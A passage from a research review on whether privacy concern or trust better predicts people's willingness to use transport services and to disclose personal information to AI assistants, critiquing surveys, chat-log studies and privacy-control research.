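Earlier MaaS studies have produced mixed findings on whether privacy concern affects adoption. Belen-Saglam and colleagues describe a survey of 1,000 people in Madrid by Lopez-Carreiro and colleagues, in which privacy attitudes affected adoption indirectly, by changing what people expected of the service. Participants rated statements about, for example, agreeing to share personal information with companies when using apps. These statements come close to measuring willingness to share, which may be why they were linked to adoption when the British concern scores were not. In the British structural model, the link from trust also ran through expectations of the service. A later survey in the Randstad, the urban region around Amsterdam and Rotterdam, found that privacy issues influenced intention to adopt MaaS.

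Between October 2015 and February 2016, the Greek city of Trikala ran six driverless minibuses on a 2.4 km route with nine stops. *Investigating Users' Acceptance of Autonomous Buses by Examining Their Willingness to Use* (Niavis, Gavanas and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2018 survey of 654 residents who had ridden them at least once. Respondents answered one question about trust, "Do you trust the AB [autonomous bus] service provider?", on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average was 4.9. About 36% said they would use the buses if the service became permanent.

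Trust still predicted willingness to use the buses in a model that also included perceived usefulness, perceived safety and convenience, previous use, age, gender and income. Niavis and colleagues compared the predictors using the Shapley–Owen method, which averages how much each one improves the model when added to every possible combination of the others. Usefulness accounted for 62.7% of the model's explanatory power, and trust for 7.6%.

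The gap between Trikala and Britain is smaller than it looks. A rough version of the same calculation for the British survey groups trust with news about misuse and treats benefits separately. Trust and news explain 9.5% of the variance when they enter the model first and about 0.2% when they enter last. The average is just under 5 percentage points, or about 9% of the 55.8% that the whole model explains. In both places, expected usefulness mattered far more than trust.

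Trust may have remained significant in Trikala for several reasons. Residents were judging a particular provider, whose buses they had ridden. The statements about usefulness began with "I believe that ABs", so people could call the buses useful without saying they were personally interested in them. The sample was also twice as large, which makes small effects easier to detect.

But passengers who said they trusted the provider of a driverless bus may have meant only that they trusted it to run the buses competently. Niavis and colleagues did not ask about data privacy, so their survey shows that trust in a specific provider can predict use even after accounting for usefulness, but not whether trust in how the provider handles data does the same.

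Niavis and colleagues also asked what people would pay for a ride if a conventional bus cost €1. The average answer was about €0.50. Trust mattered more here, accounting for 16.8% of what the model explained. According to the model, a person with average trust would pay €0.49, and the same person with complete trust would pay €0.62.

Two Norwegian studies did examine privacy. *Listening to users' personal privacy concerns* (Huang, 2022) used qualitative and quantitative methods to study a MaaS pilot. People called privacy an issue but weren't necessarily worried about their own, and their trust in mobility providers could override the concerns they had. The first finding fits Brown's suggestion that people may feel they ought to sound worried. It could also mean that they think companies threaten privacy in general but see no danger to themselves in a travel app.

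*The Impact of Trust and Privacy Concern on User's Intention to Use* (2021), a master's thesis on the city of Stavanger, separates people's general privacy concern from the risk they see in sharing their location. Trust and this location risk both directly affected whether people intended to use smart mobility services, while privacy concern mattered much less. The British survey had no question like the one about location. If it had, worry about data might have predicted intended use after all, because people would have been judging a risk the app really poses.

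### An experiment on what people would disclose

Hesselmann, Gertheiss and Müller (2021), in *Ride Sharing & Data Privacy*, came closest to studying disclosure. They asked 127 people, mostly young adults in Germany, about 15 pieces of information that a ride-sharing service might request, including first name, employer and bank details. Participants rated how fair it would be to request each one and how likely they would be to disclose it. They did this under four conditions: other users could see the information, other users could not see it, the participant could choose who saw it, or the service checked that it was genuine without showing it to anyone else. The first was the most common practice among the 12 services the researchers had examined.

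Hesselmann and colleagues did not measure privacy concern, because earlier research had found that it rarely had much influence on disclosure. They compared each of the other conditions with the one in which everyone could see the information. Of the 90 comparisons, 54 were statistically significant. Giving people control over who saw their information increased perceived fairness, likelihood of disclosure or both for each of the 15 items.

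Hiding information from other users did not always make people more willing to share it. People were more willing to provide a profile picture, or the type of car they drove, when other users could see it, which makes sense because a passenger needs to recognise the car. They were more comfortable giving bank details if the service verified them, but less comfortable giving their first name if that meant sending a copy of their ID. They were happy for the service to verify their social media profile but reluctant to show it to other users.

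These results support contextual integrity, since people's answers depended on who would receive the information and on what terms. A single score for general concern could not capture this, because the same person may want to show one fact and hide another.

The experiment has an advantage over the surveys because the researchers changed the conditions themselves instead of inferring their effect from differences between people. But participants only said what they would disclose, and many came through the mailing lists of one technical university. Each participant also rated all four conditions, which made the differences between conditions easy to notice. Someone signing up for a real ride-sharing service usually sees only one set of terms.

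## In surveys of AI assistant users, does concern or trust better predict willingness to share?

Heering and colleagues asked people about websites in general, then about a kind of travel app that few people in the UK knew. Surveys of AI assistant users can avoid that mismatch by asking about the assistant itself and what people would tell it. Two surveys have measured concern, trust and intended disclosure in the same people. In one, concern predicted intended disclosure far better than trust did. In the other, trust was the better predictor, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In both, unlike in the travel app survey, more worried people were less willing to share.

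### What people say they would tell an assistant

Niu, Mazhar and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding User Disclosure Intentions in Generative AI*, surveyed 1,034 people in China who used text-based assistants such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Doubao. They recruited participants through a paid survey platform over two days in January 2025, with quotas to match the population of each region. About 90% of participants had a degree, and 71% used generative AI for more than half an hour a day.

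Participants rated four statements from 1 to 5. The statements were that they would provide personal information if the system needed it to function, share sensitive data in return for personalised services, reveal private details to improve the interaction, and volunteer extra information without being asked. The average score was 3.43. Intended disclosure correlated more strongly with privacy concern (−0.73) than with trust (0.54).

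Niu and colleagues then fitted a structural equation model that also included how independent and how empathetic people thought the AI was. The standardised coefficient was −0.541 for concern and 0.095 for trust. Both were statistically significant, but the one for concern was more than five times as large in magnitude.

Perceived empathy overlaps with trust (a correlation of 0.59), so it may account for some of trust's effect. But this explains only part of the difference, because the published correlations imply that a regression with trust and concern alone would give coefficients of about 0.20 and −0.63. The trust questions were also a less consistent measure than the concern questions, which tends to weaken trust's coefficient. Correcting for this raises it to about 0.26, still much smaller in size than concern's.

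A correlation of −0.73 is surprisingly strong, given that Baruh and colleagues found −0.13 when they pooled studies of concern and sharing. Concern usually correlates more strongly with intentions than with behaviour, but the survey's wording probably strengthened the correlation too. One of the five concern statements was "I often think twice before providing my personal information to generative AI platforms". Agreeing with that is close to saying you would rather not disclose, so the concern scale partly measured willingness to share.

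The spread of the answers also gave concern an advantage over trust as a predictor. Concern scores had a kurtosis of −1.64, below the value of about −1.2 for a completely even spread, which suggests that participants split into a worried group and an unworried one. Most trust scores were close to 4 out of 5, which left few distrustful people to compare with the trusting ones.

*Disclosure Intention in Generative AI* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 302 people, who reported their incomes in yuan. The sample was 71% women, and 91% were between 18 and 35. Three statements covered their present and future intentions to disclose personal information to generative AI. In a regression predicting these intentions, the standardised coefficients were 0.306 for trust, −0.242 for concern and 0.182 for the expected benefit of personalisation. Together they explained 28.5% of the variance, adjusted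 for the number of predictors.

Trust and concern both matter in this survey, but the results cannot establish which matters more. Qiu and colleagues conclude that trust had the strongest explanatory power, but the two coefficients differ in size by only 0.064, and the published figures imply a standard error of about 0.09 for that difference. There is also no sign of a privacy paradox, even in the weak sense of high concern alongside high willingness to share. Respondents were, on average, fairly relaxed about privacy (their mean concern was 2.37 out of 5) and fairly willing to share.

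Trust still predicted willingness to share after Qiu and colleagues controlled for perceived benefit. The correlations imply a trust coefficient of 0.32 without personalisation benefit in the regression, and it was 0.31 with it. In the transport survey, adding benefits to the model left trust with almost no predictive power. One likely reason for the difference is that trust and benefit were only weakly correlated (0.19) among Qiu's participants. The benefit questions covered only whether disclosing personal information would bring better and more personal answers, not how useful people found the assistant overall. Someone who depends on an assistant at work may both trust it and tell it a lot, and this regression would attribute some of the effect of that dependence to trust.

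Niu and colleagues did not measure perceived benefit, which is odd because they built on the Technology Acceptance Model, a theory in which usefulness is one of the two main reasons people adopt a technology. Two of their disclosure statements mention a benefit, so participants who expected none had a reason to disagree with those statements no matter how much they trusted the system.

### What people say they would use

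Other surveys have asked about using AI rather than disclosing things to it. The closest to disclosure is *A Study on the Factors Associated with College Students’ Intention* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), which asked 375 students about using AI for emotional support and psychological self-help. Such use is hard without revealing something personal. Students who trusted the service more, found it more useful or thought it easier to access were more likely to say they would use it. Trust remained significant in a model that included usefulness. Students who worried more were less likely to say they would use the service, only partly because they trusted it less.

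*Understanding ChatGPT adoption among medical students* (Lone, Alshebami and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 243 students at a Saudi university between February and April 2026. Privacy concern did not predict whether they intended to use ChatGPT (0.099, with a 95% range of −0.05 to 0.25). The range excludes a negative effect of the size that Niu or Qiu found. The strongest predictor was how much students liked trying new technology (0.579). The survey did not measure trust, so it cannot compare trust with concern. Lone and colleagues suggest that privacy may matter less to students using ChatGPT to study than to people handling sensitive personal or clinical information.

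*In ChatGPT-Powered Virtual Influencers We (Dis)Trust?* (Jin, 2026) surveyed 467 ChatGPT users in the United States. Its outcome was even further from disclosure. Participants said whether they would buy products promoted by ChatGPT-powered virtual influencers, which are computer-generated characters that advertise to followers. Trust in ChatGPT predicted this intention with a coefficient of 0.52 (about 0.46 standardised) in a model that also included how much people felt they gained economically from AI.

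Jin did not estimate a direct effect of concern on intended purchases, but the two were positively correlated, at 0.53. The published correlations imply that a regression would give coefficients of 0.58 for trust, 0.14 for concern and 0.20 for perceived benefit. Taken literally, worrying about ChatGPT and privacy makes people slightly more inclined to buy from a salesperson that runs on it. Jin treats a related result, that some of the more worried users saw greater benefits in ChatGPT, as evidence for the privacy paradox. But Jin's participants were not deciding whether to disclose anything, and the way people fill in questionnaires is a simpler explanation.

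*From Framework to Practice* (Campbell, Bobkova and Shrestha, 2026) studied protective behaviour instead, in a survey of 469 Canadians aged 16 to 24 who had used a voice assistant in the previous month. Participants reported how often they reviewed permissions or deleted their voice history, and whether they refused certain features or took other steps to protect their data. Those who perceived more privacy risk, measured mainly with statements about worry and unease, tended to report more protective behaviour (a correlation of 0.307). Trust was almost unrelated to it (0.045).

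The table sets these results side by side. The coefficients are standardised unless the table states otherwise.

| Study | Sample and country | Outcome | Concern | Trust | What the trust questions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | 1,034 generative AI users, China | Intended disclosure | −0.54 | 0.10 | Mostly the answers |
| Qiu and colleagues | 302 people, 24% of them non-users, China (incomes in yuan) | Intended disclosure | −0.24 | 0.31 | Mostly data handling |
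| Fan and colleagues | 375 college students, researchers based in China | Intended use for mental health | Negative | Positive | Whether the system is credible and reliable |
| Lone and colleagues | 243 medical students, Saudi Arabia | Intended use of ChatGPT | 0.10 (not significant) | Not measured | – |
| Jin | 467 ChatGPT users, United States | Intended purchases | 0.53 (correlation only) | 0.46 | Both |
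| Campbell and colleagues | 469 voice assistant users aged 16–24, Canada | Protective behaviour | 0.31 (correlation only) | 0.05 (correlation only, not significant) | Both |

Concern was associated with less willingness in the three surveys about personal information or emotional support, but not in the two about studying or shopping. This fits Masur's finding that concern predicts behaviour better when the questions match the behaviour closely. It also fits contextual integrity, since a worried student has little to hold back when asking about anatomy revision. But researchers seem to have studied people in China in all three surveys with a negative result and not in the other two, so the country or the wording might explain the difference instead.

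### Trust in the answers and trust in the company

Most of these surveys did not separate trust in how the provider handles conversations from trust in the assistant's answers. A person can have either without the other. For example, a patient may believe that an assistant's medical advice is accurate and still expect the company to use the conversation for advertising.

Three of Niu and colleagues' four trust statements were that generative AI is believable, that its information is credible and that its responses are accurate. The fourth, that the platforms are trustworthy, could refer to either kind of trust. *Integrating AI Literacy with the TPB-TAM Framework*, a study of Chinese university students, has the same problem. Its trust statements were that generative AI functions reliably, that it can be trusted and that it is feasible to use for learning. Its only statement about privacy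 worries is part of a scale of ethical behaviour, alongside "I try not to abuse GenAI". Averaging the answers on that scale counts worry as good conduct, so the result reveals little about whether worried students share less.

In health care, *Trust and Acceptance Challenges in the Adoption of AI Applications* reports a survey of 1,100 people in which trust meant believing that an AI system can make valid and accurate decisions. Trust had a correlation of 0.808 with intention to use the system, so the two scores share about 65% of their variance. It is hard to say that one explains the other, because thinking a diagnostic system is accurate and being willing to use it may be the same opinion.

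Trust in an assistant's answers is close to perceived benefit, because an assistant that gives wrong answers isn't much use. It can still affect disclosure, since people have little reason to describe symptoms to a system they expect to misread them. But it has no bearing on whether people share because they expect the company to behave well.

Qiu and colleagues' trust questions come closest to that. One was about reliability, and the other three covered whether generative AI would handle information as promised, protect it and process it securely. Jin's scale mixed the two kinds of trust, with statements that ChatGPT is trustworthy, keeps its promises and protects privacy. Campbell and colleagues included a statement that manufacturers handle voice data responsibly, which averaged 2.38 out of 5, one of the lowest scores in the survey. But they averaged it with statements about whether the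 apps give fair recommendations and whether users understand what data the apps collect, so their results don't show separately how trust in manufacturers relates to protective behaviour.

Trust in data handling had a coefficient of 0.31 in Qiu's survey, while trust that was mostly about answers had a coefficient of 0.10 in Niu's. This difference would make sense if people decide what to reveal by thinking about what will happen to it. But the two surveys also differed in their samples, outcome statements and other predictors. A better test would ask the same people both kinds of question and score them separately, which none of the six surveys in the table did.

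In Niu's model, how empathetic people found the AI was the strongest predictor of trust (0.504) and was also associated with lower privacy concern (−0.335). Niu and colleagues recommend that developers emphasise independence and empathy to build trust and reduce concern. A company could follow that advice and make its assistant sound kinder without changing how long it keeps a conversation or who can read it. The kinder tone would then be much like the irrelevant reassurance in the MIT experiment.

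### How one questionnaire can make trust look stronger

All of these researchers measured trust, concern and willingness to share in one sitting, usually on a single agreement scale. As in the transport survey, people who tend to agree with whatever they read can therefore make trust look like a better predictor than concern.

Suppose the true correlations with intended disclosure are 0.30 for trust and −0.30 for concern, so that the two matter equally. Suppose also that the habit of agreeing accounts for 20% of the variance in every score and has nothing to do with people's opinions. Opinions then account for the other 80%, and the shared habit adds 0.20 to every correlation:

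- Trust: 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.44
- Concern: 0.8 × (−0.30) + 0.20 = −0.04

If respondents tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, a researcher could find that trust predicts disclosure and concern does not, even when the two matter equally. If this tendency accounted for about a tenth of the variance in the transport survey, correlations of 0.15 for trust and −0.15 for concern would become the 0.24 and −0.03 that Heering and colleagues reported. This does not show that the tendency affected their results, only that a small amount of it would be enough to produce them.

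This seems to have happened in Jin's data. One trust statement was "I can count on ChatGPT technology to protect my privacy", and one concern statement expressed doubts about how well ChatGPT protects privacy. People who agree with one should mostly disagree with the other, yet the trust and concern scores were positively correlated, at 0.486. All 15 correlations among Jin's six measures were positive, and the smallest was 0.443.

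The Saudi survey has milder signs of the same thing. Students who said they liked trying new technology also scored higher on fear of technology (0.386). Concern correlated at 0.356 with intention to use ChatGPT, but this shrank to 0.099 once the other scores were in the model. Lone and colleagues suggest that students who follow technology closely may know more about its privacy risks. That is a reasonable explanation for the link with concern, but it does not explain why enthusiasts would be more afraid.

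Researchers often check for this kind of bias with Harman's single-factor test, which looks at whether one factor accounts for more than half the variance in all the answers. Lone and colleagues found that the first factor accounted for 41%, so their survey passed. But a survey can pass the test and still be badly distorted, because in the example above a habit that accounted for 20% was enough to hide the effect of concern completely. Lone and colleagues accept that the test cannot rule out the bias, and recommend measuring the variables at different times or using records of what people did.

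The habit of agreeing with survey statements pushes negative correlations towards zero, so it cannot explain the strong negative results for concern. It was probably weaker in the Niu survey, where the researchers removed people who failed attention checks (one asked whether they studied for 50 hours a day) or finished in under three minutes.

### One attitude measured twice

The problem with those surveys is that trust and low concern may be the same attitude. Qiu and colleagues asked people whether they trusted generative AI to protect their information and whether they worried that it would leak their information. Few people are likely to answer yes to both.

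This overlap makes it hard to say how much either one matters. Qiu's published figures imply that trust and concern together explain about 19 percentage points of variance beyond what expected benefit explains. Of these, 8 points are unique to trust and just under 5 to concern. Trust and concern share the other 6 or so, which no statistical method can divide without an assumption about which causes which. The overlap is larger in Niu's data, where trust explains 29% of the variance in intended disclosure as the only predictor but adds less than 3 points once concern is in the regression.

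Researchers have made different assumptions about how concern and trust are related. Fan and colleagues assumed that worry makes people less trusting, so part of the effect of concern passes through trust. Niu and colleagues included no path between the two, despite a correlation of −0.548. One could equally assume that distrust of a company makes people worry about their data, in which case some of the large coefficient that Niu and colleagues report for concern is really the effect of trust. A single survey fits each of these assumptions about equally well, so a finding that trust or concern is the stronger predictor may reflect the choice of model rather than the people surveyed.

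### Trusting what one already uses

Trust may also result from use. Campbell and colleagues compared young people who used a voice assistant daily or weekly with those who used one monthly or less. The frequent users reported more trust (2.69 against 2.35 out of 5), less perceived risk (3.50 against 3.72) and greater perceived benefits (3.54 against 2.43). The gap was about 1.4 standard deviations for benefits, 0.5 for trust and 0.2 for risk.

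Campbell and colleagues suggest that people who see more benefit and less risk may choose to use an assistant more often, or that regular use may make the risks feel normal. The second explanation would produce a correlation between trust and use even if trust had never led anyone to start. Brown's online shopper similarly stopped being frightened after nothing went wrong.

Niu and Jin recruited only people who already used these systems, which excluded anyone kept away by worry or distrust. Jin acknowledges that this may overstate trust, and it may also hide part of the effect of concern. Qiu and colleagues included 72 people who had never used generative AI and could only guess how well it handles information. If users both trust these systems more and are more willing to tell them things, some of the link between trust and intended disclosure reflects the difference between users and non-users.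 Qiu and colleagues did not analyse the two groups separately, though they recommend that future studies do so.

In the Canadian survey, 51% of participants also used a voice assistant at least weekly, even though average trust was the lowest of the survey's five scores, at 2.52. In earlier focus groups by the same researchers, some young people felt that the devices would record them "no matter what". One participant had disconnected the phone's internal microphone and used a Bluetooth one for calls. In the survey, the most common form of protection by a wide margin was refusing certain features (3.98 out of 5), while few people regularly deleted their voice history (2.47). Many of these users seem to have kept the assistant but limited what they let it do, without coming to trust the company.

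## What do people actually tell AI assistants, and do they protect themselves?

Chat logs show what people actually typed to an assistant, rather than what they think they would tell it when asked in a survey. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. They collected the histories in February 2026, from a main sample of 1,057 people recruited through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The donors had written 1,242,109 messages, and a language model labelled 428,865 of these (34.5%) as containing personal information.

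Earlier researchers often worked with conversations that had already become public. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2024) found widespread disclosure in such logs and showed that software built to detect names and contact details misses much of it. The donated histories, by contrast, cover each person's whole use of ChatGPT and come with their age, gender and country.

### What the logs contain

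Most of the personal information was fairly ordinary. Job and education accounted for 25.1% of the flagged messages, lifestyle and habits for 18.7%, and mood or personality for 11.6%. Physical and mental health together accounted for 5.3%, or about 23,000 messages, which was less than 2% of all messages. About 8,000 more fell under account credentials, a category that includes passwords.

The mix of subjects varied by country. Mood and personality made up 16.9% of flagged messages in Brazil but only 5.1% in Nigeria, where location was the most common subject (19.1%).

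People disclosed things early and kept doing so. Half of the donors had disclosed something by the time they had written 14% of their messages. On average, 52.2% of a person's flagged messages came in the first half of their history, so flagged messages became slightly less common over time. They should have become more common if the main pattern were that people tell an assistant more as they come to trust it. Growing trust and growing caution could still have cancelled each other out.

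### What counted as a disclosure

Zaman and Garimella classified the messages with Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. They took 20 categories of personal information from *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) and asked the model to choose the closest one for each message or answer that there was no personal disclosure.

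The researchers instructed the model to assume that users are asking about themselves unless they clearly say otherwise. A student who asks about diabetes symptoms for an essay could therefore count as disclosing a health problem. In one published example, a remark about blocking adverts in Firefox counts as a disclosure about lifestyle. The 34.5% is therefore closer to the share of messages that might reveal something about the user than to the share in which users knowingly confided something.

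The classifier's accuracy is also uncertain. One of the researchers checked 100 of its outputs by hand, but the paper gives accuracy figures only for a different task, guessing users' demographics. Errors could matter a lot because most messages contain nothing personal. Suppose the classifier caught 90% of real disclosures and wrongly flagged 20% of the other messages. If x is the true share of messages with personal information, then 0.9x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.345, so x is about 21%. If it wrongly flagged only 10% of the other messages, the true share would be about 31%.

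The paper is also inconsistent about which messages the model sorted into categories. One passage describes sorting only messages that an earlier filter had flagged for statements about age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, while another describes evaluating all 1.24 million. The second account fits the results better, since age and gender together make up less than 2% of the flagged messages.

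The donors may not be typical either. People willing to hand over their entire chat history for money may worry less about privacy than others, which would make their logs more revealing than most people's. Zaman and Garimella acknowledge that their participants were also younger, more fluent in English and more familiar with technology than their national populations. But some people may have deleted their most sensitive chats before exporting the rest, which would make the logs less revealing.

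### What people reveal without saying it

Users can reveal facts they never state. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which donors explicitly described themselves, then asked the same model to infer each donor's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a guess is right with how many of the true cases it catches. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common answer.

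The model relied partly on stereotypes to reach these scores. It classified 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they had asked about technical subjects, and it did not correctly identify the age bracket of any of the 59 donors over 45. People who are careful about what they say are therefore only partly protected, and they can also end up with a false profile.

### No study has matched logs with concern

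Zaman and Garimella did not measure privacy concern, so the donated logs cannot show whether worried people disclosed less. No published study appears to have linked chat logs to the same users' concern scores, which would be the most direct test of the privacy paradox for AI assistants.

Some researchers have come close to linking people's privacy concerns to what they actually share. Cögendez and colleagues linked chat logs to personality traits. Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that 668 ChatGPT users in the United States and the United Kingdom shared more than 62,000 chats, from which a model predicted traits such as agreeableness with up to 60% accuracy. For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied real ChatGPT conversations and interviewed 19 users, asking them to go through their own chats and describe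 any concerns. They found that people constantly traded privacy against usefulness and convenience, but 19 interviews cannot show how strongly concern is related to disclosure.

Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues (2025), in *AI is from the devil*, asked people how often they shared various kinds of personal information with chatbots and had them rate statements from the Internet Users' Information Privacy Concerns scale. Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PrivacySim*, combined some of these answers with answers from four other studies, for 1,000 people in all. They tested whether language models could predict each person's answers about data sharing from a description of that person. The best model matched 40.4% of the answers. Stated privacy attitudes alone were often not the most useful information to give the models.

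This result is weak evidence that concern does not matter, because it depends on how well the models used the information. A model that predicts worried people will refuse everything will do badly even if they do share somewhat less. The answers were also self-reports or responses to imagined situations.

### What people say they hold back

People have limits on what they are willing to tell an assistant. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used an assistant at least once a month. It asked how willing they were to share 12 kinds of information, assuming that each was relevant to what they were doing. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) surveyed 267 users in the United States, recruited through social media and acquaintances, and asked them to tick the kinds of information they were most hesitant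 to share.

The table sets both results beside the donated logs.

| Information | UK users not at all willing to share it | US users hesitant to share it | Share of flagged messages in the donated logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or credit card details | 93% | 95% | no separate category |
| Contact details | 66% | 83% (phone number) | 2.0% (personal identifiers) |
| Income or budget | 28% | 29% | 5.9% |
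| Health | 21% | 70% | 5.3% |
| Religion | 17% (with politics) | 19% | 3.0% |
| Sexual orientation | 14% | 19% | 0.1% |

The two surveys agree closely except on health. The wording may explain the difference, since only the British participants were told to assume the information was relevant. When Malki and colleagues first tried the question without that instruction, many people found it hard to answer because they couldn't picture a reason to share the information. As contextual integrity predicts, someone may be reluctant to give a chatbot their medical history in general and still describe a rash to find out what it is.

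The logs fit these stated limits fairly well, since they rarely contain contact details and often cover work, study and habits. But a subject may be rare because it seldom comes up rather than because people hold it back, and the people who donated logs lived in different countries from those surveyed.

People may also tell an assistant more than they would like because they get better answers that way. Some of Malki's participants removed personal details from their messages and found the replies too generic to be useful. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 Americans who had found a chatbot empathetic. Most did not believe it cared about them, but they still reported telling it more sensitive things than they otherwise would have, because they felt it understood their situation in detail and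 helped. This supports the privacy calculus, although the benefit seems to grow during the conversation rather than being weighed beforehand.

Trust seems to have been a weak motive in the American survey. Participants had all used a chatbot, but they rated their confidence that chatbots handle personal data securely and responsibly at only 1.98 out of 5, and about 61% were uncomfortable sharing personal information.

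### Few people use the privacy controls, and many misunderstand them

Malki and colleagues listed eight steps to protect privacy, and participants had taken an average of 1.4 of them. About 31% had deleted their chat history, 27% had removed sensitive details from their messages and 24% had read the privacy policy. Only 15 people (7%) had opted out of having their conversations used for training. An earlier study, *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (2024), found that only 24% of participants used any strategy to protect their privacy when talking to chatbots.

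Gumusel and colleagues found more willingness to act, with 41% saying they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation. But in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), people who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health rarely read privacy policies or adjusted their settings, though they often advised others to. This recalls Brown's suggestion that people feel they ought to sound careful about privacy.

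Those who do act may get less protection than they expect. Malki and colleagues asked what happens when someone opts out of training. Only 54% correctly answered that the company would not train on their future data but that the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought the model would also lose what it had learned from them, and 10% thought the company would keep training on their data.

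Participants also misunderstood deletion, the most common protective step. About 76% thought the company would permanently erase their chats immediately, although OpenAI's standard deletion period was 30 days. More than half expected the model to eventually lose what it had learned from deleted chats. Reliably removing one person's data from a large model means training it again from scratch, which would be far too expensive for every request. People who believe deletion removes everything they shared may feel safe telling the assistant more.

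The low rate of opting out doesn't look like a privacy paradox, because most of Malki's participants weren't worried about training. When asked about ten possible uses and misuses of chat data, 74% were not at all or only slightly concerned about training, and 9% were quite or very concerned, close to the 7% who had opted out. Far more were quite or very concerned about a hacker leaking their chats (63%) or a company using their chats to predict their finances and selling the results to credit agencies (59%), and opting out of training would do little to prevent either.

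Malki and colleagues did not test whether people who worried about training were more likely to opt out. They found that people who used assistants for work or used several assistants were more likely to do so. But only 15 people opted out, so the sizes of these differences are very uncertain.

Some participants had given up on protecting themselves. One said that even people who avoid the apps are "still hoovered up as a data point". But only 14 people expressed this kind of cynicism or distrust, and it made some of them more careful about what they shared.

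### Does knowledge protect people more than concern does?

Another explanation for the lack of protection, offered in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), is that people do not know what companies do with their chats. Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants through Prolific in June 2026. The results are weighted to match the age and education of American AI users.

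More than 80% of respondents rated their concern about how companies used their conversations at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. About 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection.

Zou counted how many of five protective tools each person had used: temporary chats, deleting history, memory controls, using the service without signing in, and paying for a plan for privacy reasons. Zou then used a regression to predict this number from concern, knowledge and other characteristics. The table gives the main coefficients.

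| Predictor | Change in number of tools used | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Knows whether the assistant trains on conversations | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Employer restricts AI use | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Each extra point of concern (1 to 5) | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Each extra platform used | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Each extra year of age | −0.008 | 0.002 |

Zou concludes that "action is gated by knowledge, not concern" and that the privacy paradox is a problem of information, but the regression does not support the part about concern. Knowledge has the largest coefficient because its coefficient compares people who know the policy with those who do not, while the coefficient for concern covers a single step on a five-point scale. Someone with the highest concern would use about 0.67 more tools than someone with the lowest, which is twice the difference for knowledge.

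That comparison favours concern because few people gave the lowest scores. A fairer comparison is how much each predictor adds to the model. The whole regression explains 18.2% of the variance in the number of tools people used. Based on the published coefficients and standard errors, knowledge adds about 1.6 percentage points to this and concern about 1.4, so by this measure both are weak predictors of similar strength.

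The regression probably understates the effect of concern because it also includes how much people said they would pay for privacy. Zou found that more concerned people put a higher value on privacy, so some of the effect of concern shows up as an effect of willingness to pay.

The effect of knowledge may be overstated because people can learn the policy while looking for privacy settings, rather than looking for settings because they know the policy. In ChatGPT's design as of autumn 2024, the memory controls and the switch for training were in neighbouring tabs of the same settings panel, so someone who opened it to turn off memory could easily have found out about training. Technical skill could also explain both, since people who are good with software probably know more about data policies and use more settings.

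Zou also points out that knowledge falls by half from the youngest users to the oldest, while concern stays level, and that protective behaviour follows knowledge. But even when the regression accounts for knowledge, someone 40 years older would use about 0.32 fewer tools, nearly as large a difference as the one for knowing the policy. Older people's lower knowledge therefore explains only part of the gap.

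Strictly speaking, a "gate" means that concern leads to action only among people who know enough to act. Testing this would require estimating the effect of concern separately for people who know the policy and people who do not. The published regression instead adds the effects of concern and knowledge together. The count of tools also omits opting out of training, the tool most closely related to the policy.

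In Malki's survey, only 61 of the 211 participants knew that they could opt out of training, which supports the idea that ignorance stops people from opting out. But even if all 15 who opted out were among those 61, about three-quarters of the people who knew about the option had not used it. If everyone had known and the same share had opted out, the overall opt-out rate would have risen from 7% to about 25%. That estimate is probably too high, because people who already want to opt out are more likely to have found the setting.

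*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an interview study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, found that participants who knew a lot about data practices were not reliably more concerned about privacy or more likely to protect themselves.

Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, tested giving people privacy information when they needed it. Ten computer science students did tasks such as writing emails and summarising text, using a copy of ChatGPT that the researchers had built. In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a message containing details such as names or addresses. It highlighted these details, offered to remove or disguise them, and gave shortcuts to the training and memory settings. The students paid little attention to privacy without the panel, but became more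 aware of it and took more steps to protect it when the panel was present, including using the training opt-out.

This is encouraging, but there were only ten students, and they always had the panel in the second session. Besides informing them, the panel interrupted them and made protection easy. As in the MIT experiment on digital wallets, convenience may have mattered more than information.

### Do people trust the assistants they use?

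Zou measured trust mainly by asking people to rank providers. General trust in AI was 35% to 37% among users of each major platform, but the rankings differed much more. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher, and 66% put it above Gemini. ChatGPT ranked above Gemini by 60% to 40%, and both ranked above Microsoft's Copilot.

People also ranked an assistant higher if they used it. Among people who had heard of Claude but did not use it, 41% put it among their three most trusted platforms, compared with 76% of its users. For ChatGPT, the share was 54% among non-users and 24 points higher among users. Zou suggests that newer companies have to earn trust through use, while ChatGPT and Gemini benefit from being well known.

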